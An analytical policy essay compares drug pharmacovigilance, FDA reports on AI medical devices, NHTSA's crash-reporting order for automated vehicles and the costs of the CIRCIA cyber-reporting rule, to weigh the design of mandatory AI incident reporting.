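A regulator that receives 30 reports of liver failure in people taking a new drug can't tell from that number how dangerous the drug is, because it doesn't know how many cases went unreported and the reporting system doesn't record how many people took the drug. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that counts of AI incidents have the same defect.

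Drug regulators partly avoid the problem by comparing reports with other reports. They ask whether an event makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one drug. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

[a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Here a is the number of reports on the drug that name the event, and b is the number of reports on the drug that name only other events. The letters c and d stand for the same two numbers for all other drugs. Suppose the database contains these reports:

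| | Reports naming liver failure | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 99,800 | 100,000 |

Liver failure appears in 3% of the reports on the new drug and in 0.2% of the reports on all other drugs, so the ratio is 3 / 0.2, or 15. A common rule treats a drug and an event as a possible signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports of the pair, and a chi-squared value of at least 4 suggests that chance alone would rarely produce such an excess. This example passes easily. In a real case, *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development* gives a ratio of 8.43 for the cancer drug ribociclib and a heart rhythm disturbance called QT prolongation.

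A ratio of 15 means that liver failure makes up fifteen times as large a share of reports about the new drug as it does of reports about other drugs. It doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure fifteen times as likely. If the drug also caused a harmless rash that prompted another 1,000 reports, the ratio would fall to 7.5, although the danger to the liver would be the same.

The great advantage of the method is that it can survive very heavy under-reporting, provided that the under-reporting is even. If people report only a fraction r of every kind of reaction, all four numbers shrink by the same factor, and r cancels out of the formula. Uneven reporting is much more damaging, as some variations on the example show:

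| Change to the original reports | New drug | All other drugs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 of 1,000 | 200 of 100,000 | 15 |
| 90% of all reports disappear | 3 of 100 | 20 of 10,000 | 15 |
| News coverage multiplies reports of liver failure on the new drug by five | 150 of 1,120 | 200 of 100,000 | 67 |
| 90% of reports of liver failure on the new drug disappear | 3 of 973 | 200 of 100,000 | 1.5 |

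If nine-tenths of all reports in the database are lost, the signal remains, though with only three reports, the fewest the rule allows. The ratio falls below the threshold, however, if the only reports lost are 27 about the harm in question. Publicity raises the ratio, because after a warning or a lawsuit doctors and patients look for the event and report cases they would previously have ignored. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* lists this "stimulated reporting" among the known distortions, along with duplicate reports and confounding, where the illness or another medicine is the real cause.

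Regulators therefore treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* quotes an international working group's definition, under which a signal must be likely enough "to justify verificatory action". The FDA publishes a list of drugs with possible new risks, *Potential Signals of Serious Risks/New Safety Information*, and warns readers that listing a drug does not mean the agency has found a causal relationship. To investigate a signal, staff read the individual reports, look for cases in which the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and turn to medical records or trials.

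An AI agency could calculate the same ratio. It could check whether unauthorised deletions make up a larger share of the reports on one coding agent than of the reports on all the others, without knowing how many hours any of them ran. But it would need many reports, from several developers, sorted into the same categories. This counts against the advice of both the California report and Gailmard and colleagues to begin with a narrow set of severe harms. A narrow duty makes it feasible to investigate every report, as the NTSB does with crashes, but a dozen reports a year would be too few for this comparison.

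A developer reporting on its own products could also cause the most harmful distortion in the table. It would only need to classify the embarrassing kind of incident as user error, not hide most of its incidents. Reports from users and business customers through a voluntary channel would make this harder to do unnoticed, which is a better argument for the channel than the number of extra reports it would bring in.

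### Rare harms and common ones

Toxic epidermal necrolysis shows how much regulators can learn from a small fraction of cases. The reaction is very rare, few things other than drugs cause it, and a doctor who sees it usually asks at once what the patient has been taking. A poster by FDA staff identifies case reports as the main source of evidence for label changes on this reaction and its milder form, Stevens-Johnson syndrome, and says that a few well-documented reports may justify regulatory action when the event is this rare. Canada's 27 reports out of 674 cases could be enough to show which drugs to suspect, though they would be useless for estimating how often the reaction occurs.

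Rofecoxib caused a much more common kind of harm. Merck began selling it in 1999 as Vioxx, for arthritis and other pain. Many of its users were at an age when heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one would have been more likely to suspect smoking or blood pressure than a painkiller. The first strong evidence came in 2000 from a trial that compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen. Patients on rofecoxib had more heart attacks, but Merck argued that naproxen might have protected the other group. That explanation could not apply to a later trial, which compared rofecoxib with a placebo to test whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Patients on rofecoxib had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, against 0.78 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

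At those rates, a doctor with a hundred patients on rofecoxib would see about three such events every two years instead of three every four years. Nobody could notice that difference in one practice. Pooling the reports would not have helped much either. Even if doctors had reported every medical event in every patient, a doubling of the risk would have given a proportional reporting ratio of about 2, the usual threshold. Yet the drug had millions of users, so a doubling meant many thousands of extra heart attacks and strokes.

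Other drugs fit the same pattern. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* cites the warnings about suicidal thoughts with antidepressants and heart problems with rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. Both warnings came from analyses that pooled several trials. Depression itself can lead to suicide, and diabetes to heart disease, so a single case is weak evidence that the drug caused the harm.

Incident reports on AI will probably miss the same kind of harm. When an AI agent wipes a company's database, the event is unusual and the agent is the obvious suspect, so a few good reports could establish the flaw. If heavy chatbot use slightly raised the rate of depression or made people somewhat more likely to fall for fraud, the total harm could be far greater, but each case would look like the many that happen without AI. A regulator would have to compare groups of people to find such effects, and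 mandatory incident reporting would be a poor substitute even if companies complied fully.

### What the reports have changed

Reports contribute to a large share of regulators' safety decisions. Lester, Neyarapally and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of FDA safety‐related drug label changes in 2010*, reviewed the FDA's internal files on 371 drugs whose labels changed in 2010. Spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and others send in as cases arise, contributed to 52% of the changes. Clinical trials, the next most common source, contributed to 16%, according to *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa*. The same article cites Moore and colleagues' analysis of 2009, which found that reports formed the basis of 57% of new regulatory actions and 76% of new boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American label.

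Fewer than 52% of label changes may have begun with a report, because Lester and colleagues counted every source that contributed to a change. For some changes, a trial may have raised the question first and reports added cases later. Even so, it is hard to argue that the FDA could do without these reports.

It is harder to say how often the resulting warnings were right. FDAnews' *Most Safety-Inspired Labeling Changes Aren't Supported by Published Studies, Study Finds* reports on a Yale study of regulatory actions that followed signals in the FDA's database. Published studies supported fewer than a third of the actions. The FDA's Sentinel system, which searches insurance claims and medical records for the same kinds of harm, corroborated none. Reports may reveal dangers that nobody has yet studied, or the agency may sometimes add warnings on weak evidence. Weak evidence is tolerable for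 adding a sentence to a label, but would be much less so for a ban.

Time is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to copy the system. In Lester and colleagues' sample, the median label change came 11 years after the drug's approval. Many old drugs have had several changes, so this figure doesn't measure the delay in finding a drug's first problem. It does show that the system can still produce new safety information a decade or more after approval, which is possible because the molecule never changes. AI developers replace or modify their models within months. By the time reports on one model had accumulated, most users might have moved to another, and the agency would need to know which flaws the new model shared with the old one.

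Drugs that reach the market sooner seem to have more harms left to discover through reports. *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection* cites a study of 382 drugs in which those with expedited approval averaged 0.94 safety label changes a year, against 0.68 for the rest. Most AI systems don't have to pass anything like a drug trial before they go on sale, so presumably even more of their harms are left to discover after release.

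### Reports on AI medical devices

The FDA also regulates medical devices, including software that reads scans or interprets test results, so it has been receiving reports on AI for more than a decade. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. Manufacturers must also report near misses, which are malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. The deadline is usually 30 days, or five if the danger calls for urgent action.

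*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic study of these reports. It linked 823 AI-enabled devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Malfunctions made up 91% of the reports, so nearly all of the information came from the near-miss part of the duty.

Most of the 943 reports came from a few products. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319, mostly misidentifications, and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app accounted for 275. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, but in their table the top four product categories account for only 776, or 82%, and a category may contain several devices. On either figure, the database contains almost nothing about most AI devices on the market.

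The two products with the most reports are not necessarily the worst. Nobody knows how often people used each device, and Babic and colleagues suggest that the manufacturers may simply have been more diligent about reporting. Some of the reports on the glucose monitor concern users' own mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A system that monitors patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send an emergency alert to the right person, which could easily kill someone. An agency that ranked products by the number of reports would have focused on the wrong product and given companies a reason to report less.

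All 943 reports omit the location of the event, 32% omit the date and 30% omit the reporter's occupation. Among reports on medical devices in general, 21.9% omit the date and 12.7% omit the occupation. For several of the 943, the manufacturer tried to find out more but the user stopped replying. Location matters more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

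The FDA's categories also fit the events poorly. Both reports classified as deaths involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither reporter linked the death to the device. In another case, software for assessing blood flow to the heart wrongly indicated that a patient was healthy. The patient later had severe chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company filed this as an injury, then found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake. The categories of malfunction, injury and death provide no good way to record how a person and a program failed together. Yet an earlier study that Babic and colleagues cite, covering 2015 to 2021, found that user errors and the way people used the devices were particularly likely to cause harm.

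Outsiders have trouble even finding reports about AI devices. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* relied on screening records by hand, because the standard systems for naming devices have no codes for AI. When companies add AI to an existing product, its reports look much as they did before. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes a dispute over one such product, TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. Two patients who had strokes sued, alleging that the system's AI had contributed to their injuries. The manufacturer replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence linked the AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' allegations. Device reports aren't designed to settle such a question, but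 a field for the software version and a count of operations before and after the AI was added would have narrowed it.

Recalls provide a rough test of how much the database misses. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 AI devices, of which manufacturers had recalled 43 by August 2024. They searched for each device in the FDA's database and in manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries.

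| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| FDA reports and European notices | 16 | 8 |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 |
| FDA reports only | 36 | 6 |
| Neither | 826 | 22 |

Just over half of the recalled devices appeared in neither source, and 29 of the 43 had no report in the FDA's database. Ren and colleagues searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some reports. A manufacturer that finds a fault in its own testing can also recall a device before it harms anyone, without any incident report. The reports that did exist carried some information. Manufacturers recalled half of the devices that appeared in both sources and under 3% of those that appeared in neither, although part of this difference may be due to recalls prompting people to report.

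Better forms would fix many of these faults, but they would not help with failures that no individual event reveals. Suppose a program estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. The program might have malfunctioned, or the patient might be among the 20% who would be healthy even if the estimate were correct. Babic and colleagues point out that the error becomes visible only in a group. If the program estimates an 80% chance for each of a hundred patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly wrong, but a doctor who saw just one of those patients would have had nothing to report.

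Several well-known weaknesses of AI are of this kind. A program may become less accurate as the relationship between symptoms and disease changes, or when a hospital uses it on patients unlike those in its training data. It may work well on average but badly for one ethnic group. A skin cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin might give different answers to two patients whose moles are medically the same, and someone would have to compare the two to notice. Doctors who find a triage tool useless will probably ignore it, and most would not think to file a report.

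Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly update whenever they have significantly changed the device's training data or conditions of use. The updates would also include checks for unstable results, and the FDA could ask for accuracy figures for different groups of patients. This duty to monitor would be heavier than a duty to report events as they come to light, because the manufacturer would have to look for failures that nobody had complained about. It would also have to learn what eventually happened to the patients, which usually only the hospital knows.

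## Self-driving cars: a reporting mandate for AI with years of data

A car crash is easier to recognise than a wrong diagnosis because it leaves dents, often a police report, and sometimes a recording made by the car. The American reporting rule for automated cars is also specific to automation, whereas the FDA's device rules treat AI like any other component. The American car rule has been in force since 2021, so there are five years of results to examine.

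The rule comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can make a company recall unsafe vehicles but doesn't approve new models before they go on sale, so it relies on what happens on the road to learn about defects. Its older rules revealed little about automation. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a filing that justifies the paperwork to the White House budget office, explains that manufacturers had to report a death only if someone had alleged a defect. These reports were quarterly and did not identify which vehicles had automation. In June 2021 NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 to fill the gap.

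### Who must report, and what

The order covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, like those in Waymo's robotaxis, do all the driving within set conditions, such as the mapped streets of one city. Level 2 driver assistance systems, like Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control speed, but a human driver must watch the road throughout. The order currently requires 106 named manufacturers, developers and operators to report, but not car owners or dealers.

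A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without this window, a system that handed control back to a startled driver one second before impact would leave no record. What else makes a crash reportable depends on the kind of system:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
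| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Lesser damage, if it is likely to exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the striking | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The time allowed for reporting starts when the company receives notice of the crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly enough to include a lawsuit, a news story or a customer's phone call, even if the company disputes the claim. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the rule, gives the maximum penalty as $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA publishes the reports every month as spreadsheets, after removing personal details and anything a company has claimed as confidential business information. Companies may make that claim for only three fields: the version of the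 automation feature, whether the car was operating in the conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened.

Early in the second Trump administration, some speculated that NHTSA would repeal the order, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA instead relaxed it in an amendment that took effect on June 16, 2025. The agency gave companies five days rather than one to report the most serious crashes, partly because its staff often did not follow up for several days and most companies got in touch about notable crashes anyway. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes solely because a vehicle was towed, exempted some minor crashes of automated vehicles, and stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (May 2026),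 NHTSA kept this version and said it was planning to turn the order into a regulation.

Companies also no longer have to file a monthly statement when they have nothing to report. Such statements are tedious, but without them a company can hide a crash by filing nothing, when before it would have had to file a false statement.

NHTSA's filings provide a cost estimate based on experience, which the low-regret case has mostly lacked. The agency expects companies to file 9,574 reports and updates a year, at two hours each. It estimates the companies' total labour cost at about $2.4 million, an average of about $22,000 per company. Its own staff need about 6,600 hours, worth about $708,000, to screen the reports. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, objects that companies must also analyse every potentially reportable crash across the whole business. NHTSA's estimate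 includes no separate cost for that work. But even if the true cost were several times the official figure, it would be small for an industry of this size.

### Two sets of reports of unequal quality

NHTSA had reports of 130 crashes involving automated driving systems when it first released the data in 2022. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counted 1,493 from July 2021 to June 2025. All but 56 involved light vehicles, and the number rose quickly as companies took the human safety drivers out of their cars:

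| Year | Light-vehicle crashes | Share with no safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from July) | 65 | 5% |
| 2022 | 148 | 14% |
| 2023 | 295 | 70% |
| 2024 | 495 | 84% |
| 2025 (to June) | 434 | 89% |

In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026), who writes for the electric-vehicle site Electrek, counted nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crashes that Tesla had reported. Lambert estimates that this is about 85% of the industry's total, which implies about 4,700 crashes overall by September 2026. NHTSA expects about 3,700 new driver-assistance reports every year and says this is consistent with recent filings. These figures are hard to reconcile unless reports have surged lately or Lambert and NHTSA count duplicates differently.

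The reports on automated systems are detailed because operators monitor their fleets closely and the cars carry many sensors. Wiacek's team could therefore sort crashes by type and by what each vehicle was doing beforehand. Rear-end collisions made up 31% of the light-vehicle crashes, and in 97% of those the other vehicle ran into the automated one. In about 60% of crashes with the system on, the automated vehicle was stopped. These figures suggest that other drivers caused many of the collisions, although an automated vehicle that stops for no good reason can be partly at fault when it is hit from behind.

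Driver-assistance reports are much patchier. Private owners drive these cars, many of which record little data and transmit even less, so the manufacturer may hear of a crash from the owner weeks later, or never. If the owner doesn't mention that the system was on, the crash may never enter the data. Other manufacturers receive data from the car almost immediately. We can't tell from Tesla's 85% share whether its systems are more dangerous than its rivals', because its customers probably drive more miles with assistance on, as Lambert acknowledges, and a company with good telemetry learns about more of its crashes.

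This gives manufacturers a reason not to install better crash detection, because they would have more to report. A minimum standard for detecting crashes would address this problem more directly than a higher fine for failing to report them. NHTSA also doesn't require a company to seek further details after it files a report.

Tesla also claims confidentiality for its crash narratives, and Lambert found them blacked out in 99.9% of the company's reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld almost none of theirs. NHTSA still receives the full text and can investigate, but outsiders can't classify the crashes. Electrek has resorted to matching the remaining fields, such as the city, the month and the car's speed, with local news stories about fatal accidents.

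Neither set of reports includes mileage. In 2026, NHTSA rejected suggestions that it collect mileage, arguing that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to rank companies, and that its staff can ask for mileage once they are investigating. That is defensible, since drug regulators also find warning signs without knowing how many people took a drug. But because automated cars' mileage was growing rapidly between 2021 and 2025, nobody can tell from the order's data alone whether the cars became safer or more dangerous over that period.

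### What Cruise left out

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

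Any driver might have struggled to avoid the first impact, but the dragging was the software's failure. Cruise left it out of its first reports to NHTSA, although staff knew about it by the next morning. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise employees didn't mention the dragging and instead tried to show it by playing a video of the crash. A review Cruise later commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly.

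California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It then obtained the full video from Cruise, and on October 24 it suspended the company's permits to operate without a driver. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

The financial penalties came later and were modest. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. California's utilities regulator had already imposed a $112,500 penalty. GM had spent billions of dollars on Cruise by the time it stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, so fines of this size would have mattered little to it. The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads within weeks,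 but only an authority that issues permits can impose that sanction.

The case also shows the value of the narrative field, which Tesla withholds from the public. Cruise could have answered every tick-box question about the collision accurately and still hidden the dangerous part, which happened after the car had stopped.

### Tesla's late reports

NHTSA saw from Tesla's reports that many of the crashes had happened several months before Tesla reported them. It opened an inquiry on August 19, 2025, which covers about 2.6 million vehicles, according to the opening document, *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and told the agency it had fixed the fault, according to Claims Journal (2025).

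In its October 2025 letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, NHTSA listed more than a hundred late reports and asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash. It also asked for a history of system outages, details of in-car communication modules that might have failed, and what Tesla does when a customer's complaint conflicts with the company's data.

The reporting deadline runs from the date the company has notice of a crash. If Tesla's systems failed and nobody at the company knew about a crash, a report filed months afterwards might have been on time. The inquiry would then have exposed a weakness in the rule, which is that it penalises companies for concealing crashes they know about but not for failing to find out about them.

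Late reports are easy to spot because each one contains the date of the crash, but a missing report leaves nothing to check. In its letter, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not reported one crash that killed four people, and cited a newspaper article for that crash. As with Cruise, the question arose only because there was a second source.

Tesla responded on November 21, 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its answers secret permanently, arguing that competitors could learn from them and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear the brand. More than a year after the inquiry opened, NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding or imposed a penalty.

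### From crash reports to a recall

The case of Avride, a driverless car developer, is an example of the reporting system working as intended. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 reported crashes, many in Dallas and some in Austin, all with a human monitor in the driver's seat. Avride's cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. One crash caused a minor injury that did not need hospital treatment.

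NHTSA opened an investigation on May 6, 2026. On August 20 it received a recall notice for 223 vehicles whose software could change lanes or merge without yielding. Avride was to update all of them by the end of August. Reports of sixteen mostly harmless crashes had led to a correction in under four months, before the fault had seriously hurt anyone. This is good evidence for collecting reports of precursors. It also supports the stricter reporting triggers for automated vehicles, because NHTSA might have received few of these reports under the driver-assistance rules.

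Avride had responded to the investigation by saying that its incidents per mile were steadily falling. That may well be true, but cars with a falling crash rate can still have a specific defect that engineers can fix, and reading individual reports is a good way to find one.

The order is less useful when a dangerous event ends without a collision. In 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. They hit nobody, so the order did not require Waymo to report these events. NHTSA opened an investigation that October after a news report about one such event in Atlanta. The school district in Austin counted at least 19 more, using cameras on its buses. In December Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct the software.

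In this case, bus cameras recorded the near misses, but most near misses happen where there is no such camera. NHTSA nevertheless declined in 2026 to add near misses to the order, because doing so would increase the burden on companies. Near misses are hard to define, since a robotaxi brakes for pedestrians all day and someone would have to decide which of those events count. But passing a stopped school bus is a well-defined offence that the car's own cameras can record. Requiring companies to report a short list of such events would probably add little to the $2.4 million they already spend.

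### Waymo's record against human drivers

Crash reports can also show that a technology is safer than people feared, if the number of miles driven is known. Waymo publishes its mileage. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, its researchers combined that mileage with the crashes Waymo had reported under the order, and compared its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same areas. The paper covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. An earlier paper in the same journal had already found far fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles.

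In the larger study, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than the human benchmark. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and injury crashes between vehicles at intersections 96%.

Waymo has to report many minor scrapes that human drivers would settle between themselves, so comparing all of its crashes with all recorded human crashes would make its cars look worse than they are. The researchers focused on more serious outcomes, such as injuries and airbag deployments, and adjusted the human injury figures for crashes that never reach the police. These choices are sensible, but the adjustments are estimates, and Waymo's own employees made them. Outsiders can check the crashes against NHTSA's public files, but they have to trust the company for most of the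 mileage.

The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. About 1.3 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so average human driving would lead to roughly 0.7 deaths over the study's 56.7 million miles. Either zero deaths or one involving Waymo's cars would be consistent with ordinary human driving.

Still, the injury results strengthen the low-regret case, because they show that if fears about an AI product turn out to be exaggerated, incident reports can help an honest company prove it. But companies choose whether to publish their mileage. Waymo has good results and every reason to publicise them, while a company with a poor record can withhold its mileage so that the public can't calculate its crash rate. As long as NHTSA doesn't require mileage, the public will mostly see the favourable comparisons.

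### Phases of incident emergence

Abraham and colleagues propose a way to turn incident reports into a judgment that policymakers can act on. During an epidemic, health agencies rarely know the exact number of infections, but they can often tell whether an outbreak is growing, stable or under control, and choose measures to match. The paper defines six similar phases for any type of AI incident:

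| Phase | What it means |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, though some may have happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and very infrequent for the amount of use |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are increasing faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe effects |
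| Rare, mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls are working |

An incident type can also return to an earlier phase, for instance if a safeguard stops working. Every phase after the first depends on the rate of incidents, and California collects the figures needed to calculate that rate for self-driving cars. State rules, separate from NHTSA's order, require companies that test automated vehicles to report each collision within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year, with penalties for noncompliance.

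Abraham and colleagues compared the news-based AI Incident Database with California's collision reports and found that a regulator could learn very little from the database. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.123. When the researchers used each source to assign a phase to each month, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, while companies in California reported at least one collision in every month.

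This supports a legal duty to report, although the comparison was slightly mismatched. The news-based series apparently included Tesla crashes and some from outside California, which the researchers removed only in a later exercise. They also say the comparison covers 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span 74.

The number of incidents in the news was almost flat from late 2020 to late 2024, but incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues attribute the volume of incidents to the growth of the fleets rather than to rising danger. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

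The paper eventually recommends letting a panel of experts decide the phase, with statistics as one input. In a demonstration, the researchers read the news-based reports and picked out Waymo's arrival on California's roads, Cruise's expansion there in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. They acknowledge that these events changed how much driving took place, not how dangerous each mile was. They also assume that developers seldom make their cars less safe. A warning system exists partly to test that assumption, and a panel that accepted it could overlook a faulty software update.

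Identifying a phase is useful only if someone can respond. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company immediately suspended its automated driving, and regulators knew which company to contact. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings made with AI. They had no record of deepfake use, so they estimated it from the popularity of eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. By that measure, use rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months of the data. By then people had copied the software thousands of times, and no company or regulator could recall it.

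## Cybersecurity: what a broad reporting duty costs

NHTSA's order costs little partly because it applies only to the 106 companies it names. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would apply to more than 300,000 organisations, most of which will have nothing to report in a given year. CIRCIA is therefore a good test of how burdensome a reporting duty can become.

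Congress passed the law because no single agency had an overall view of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, such as power companies, hospitals and water systems. It put the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of collecting reports. CISA's proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), would require an organisation to report a covered incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The organisation would also have to send updates when it learned something substantially new, and keep logs and other evidence for two years after its last report.

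The proposed CIRCIA rule requires organisations to report only "substantial" incidents. An incident is substantial if it causes a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems; seriously affects the safety and resilience of its operations; disrupts its business or services; or results in unauthorised access through a compromised IT provider or supplier. Attacks that the organisation's defences block don't count, so although CIRCIA covers a great many organisations, it does not collect reports of near misses.

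The duty is still not in force more than four years after Congress passed it, while NHTSA has collected five years of crash reports. CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and then a target of May 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*). The final rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still there on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. Many commenters on the proposal wanted CISA to narrow the rule, reduce the work involved and fit it better with the duties that other agencies already impose. The rule covers 16 sectors of the economy, and settling such objections across all of them probably accounts for some of the delay.

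### The official estimate

CISA expects the rule to cover 316,244 organisations, the vast majority of them small, according to CRN's *CISA: Nearly 311,000 'Small Entities' Covered By Proposed Cyberattack Reporting Rules*. It expects them to file 210,525 reports by 2033, at a cost of $1.4 billion to industry and $1.2 billion to the federal government. That comes to about $6,900 per report for industry, or $12,400 with the government's share. But most of industry's money would go on things other than reporting:

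| Cost to industry, 2025 to 2033 | Total | Per expected report |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations outside the rule checking that it doesn't apply to them | $432 million | $2,050 |
| Covered organisations reading the rule and later guidance | $624 million | $2,960 |
| Keeping records | $306 million | $1,450 |
| Completing reports | $79 million | $380 |
| Help desk calls and enforcement | $4 million | $20 |
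| Total | $1,445 million | $6,860 |

In the first row, CISA assumes that 12.9 million organisations would each spend about 17 minutes working out that they are exempt. This would cost more than five times as much as writing all the reports. A law that names the companies it covers avoids nearly all of that cost.

Once an organisation knows the rule, filing another report costs it about $1,850, mostly to store the evidence. CISA estimates that a first report takes three hours and an update takes seven and a half. Labour costs $380 per report, not far from the roughly $250 implied by NHTSA's estimate for car crashes.

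The number of reports is largely a guess, because no comparable programme exists. CISA assumed that 5% of covered organisations would have a reportable incident each year. Defence contractors, which already have a similar duty, report at a rate of 0.725%. At that rate, CISA would receive about 2,300 incident reports a year instead of 15,800. CISA's range for all types of report is 83,760 to 463,850. At the low end, industry would still pay $1.2 billion, and the cost per report would rise to $14,700. A high cost per report may therefore mean only that a law has produced few reports.

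CISA's estimate covers the reports that organisations file, but has no separate item for deciding which events to report. If a security team investigates forty suspicious events and finds that one qualifies, CISA counts about three hours for that one. It values that time at an average of $86.29 an hour and doesn't adjust for time taken during an attack, even though the people who can best explain the attack in the first 72 hours are often the ones trying to stop it.

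The government's costs depend much less on the number of reports. CISA plans to spend $115.9 million a year on staff and technology, and says it would incur much of this however many organisations the rule covered. At about 26,000 reports a year, that is roughly $4,400 per report, more than twice what it costs an organisation to file one more report. An AI agency that received twenty reports a year could not operate on twenty times $4,400, because it would need specialists on hand whether or not anything had gone wrong.

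CISA put no dollar value on the benefits, but it published enough figures for a rough comparison. The combined cost is about $245 million a year. In a study that CISA sponsored, the costliest 5% of incidents with known losses cost at least $52 million each, so preventing five of these a year would offset the cost. But the study's data contain only about ten such incidents a year, and preventing half of them would be very hard. A typical incident cost $266,000, so CISA would have to prevent more than 900 of those a year to offset the same cost. Many losses never become public, so there are probably more incidents to prevent than the study found.

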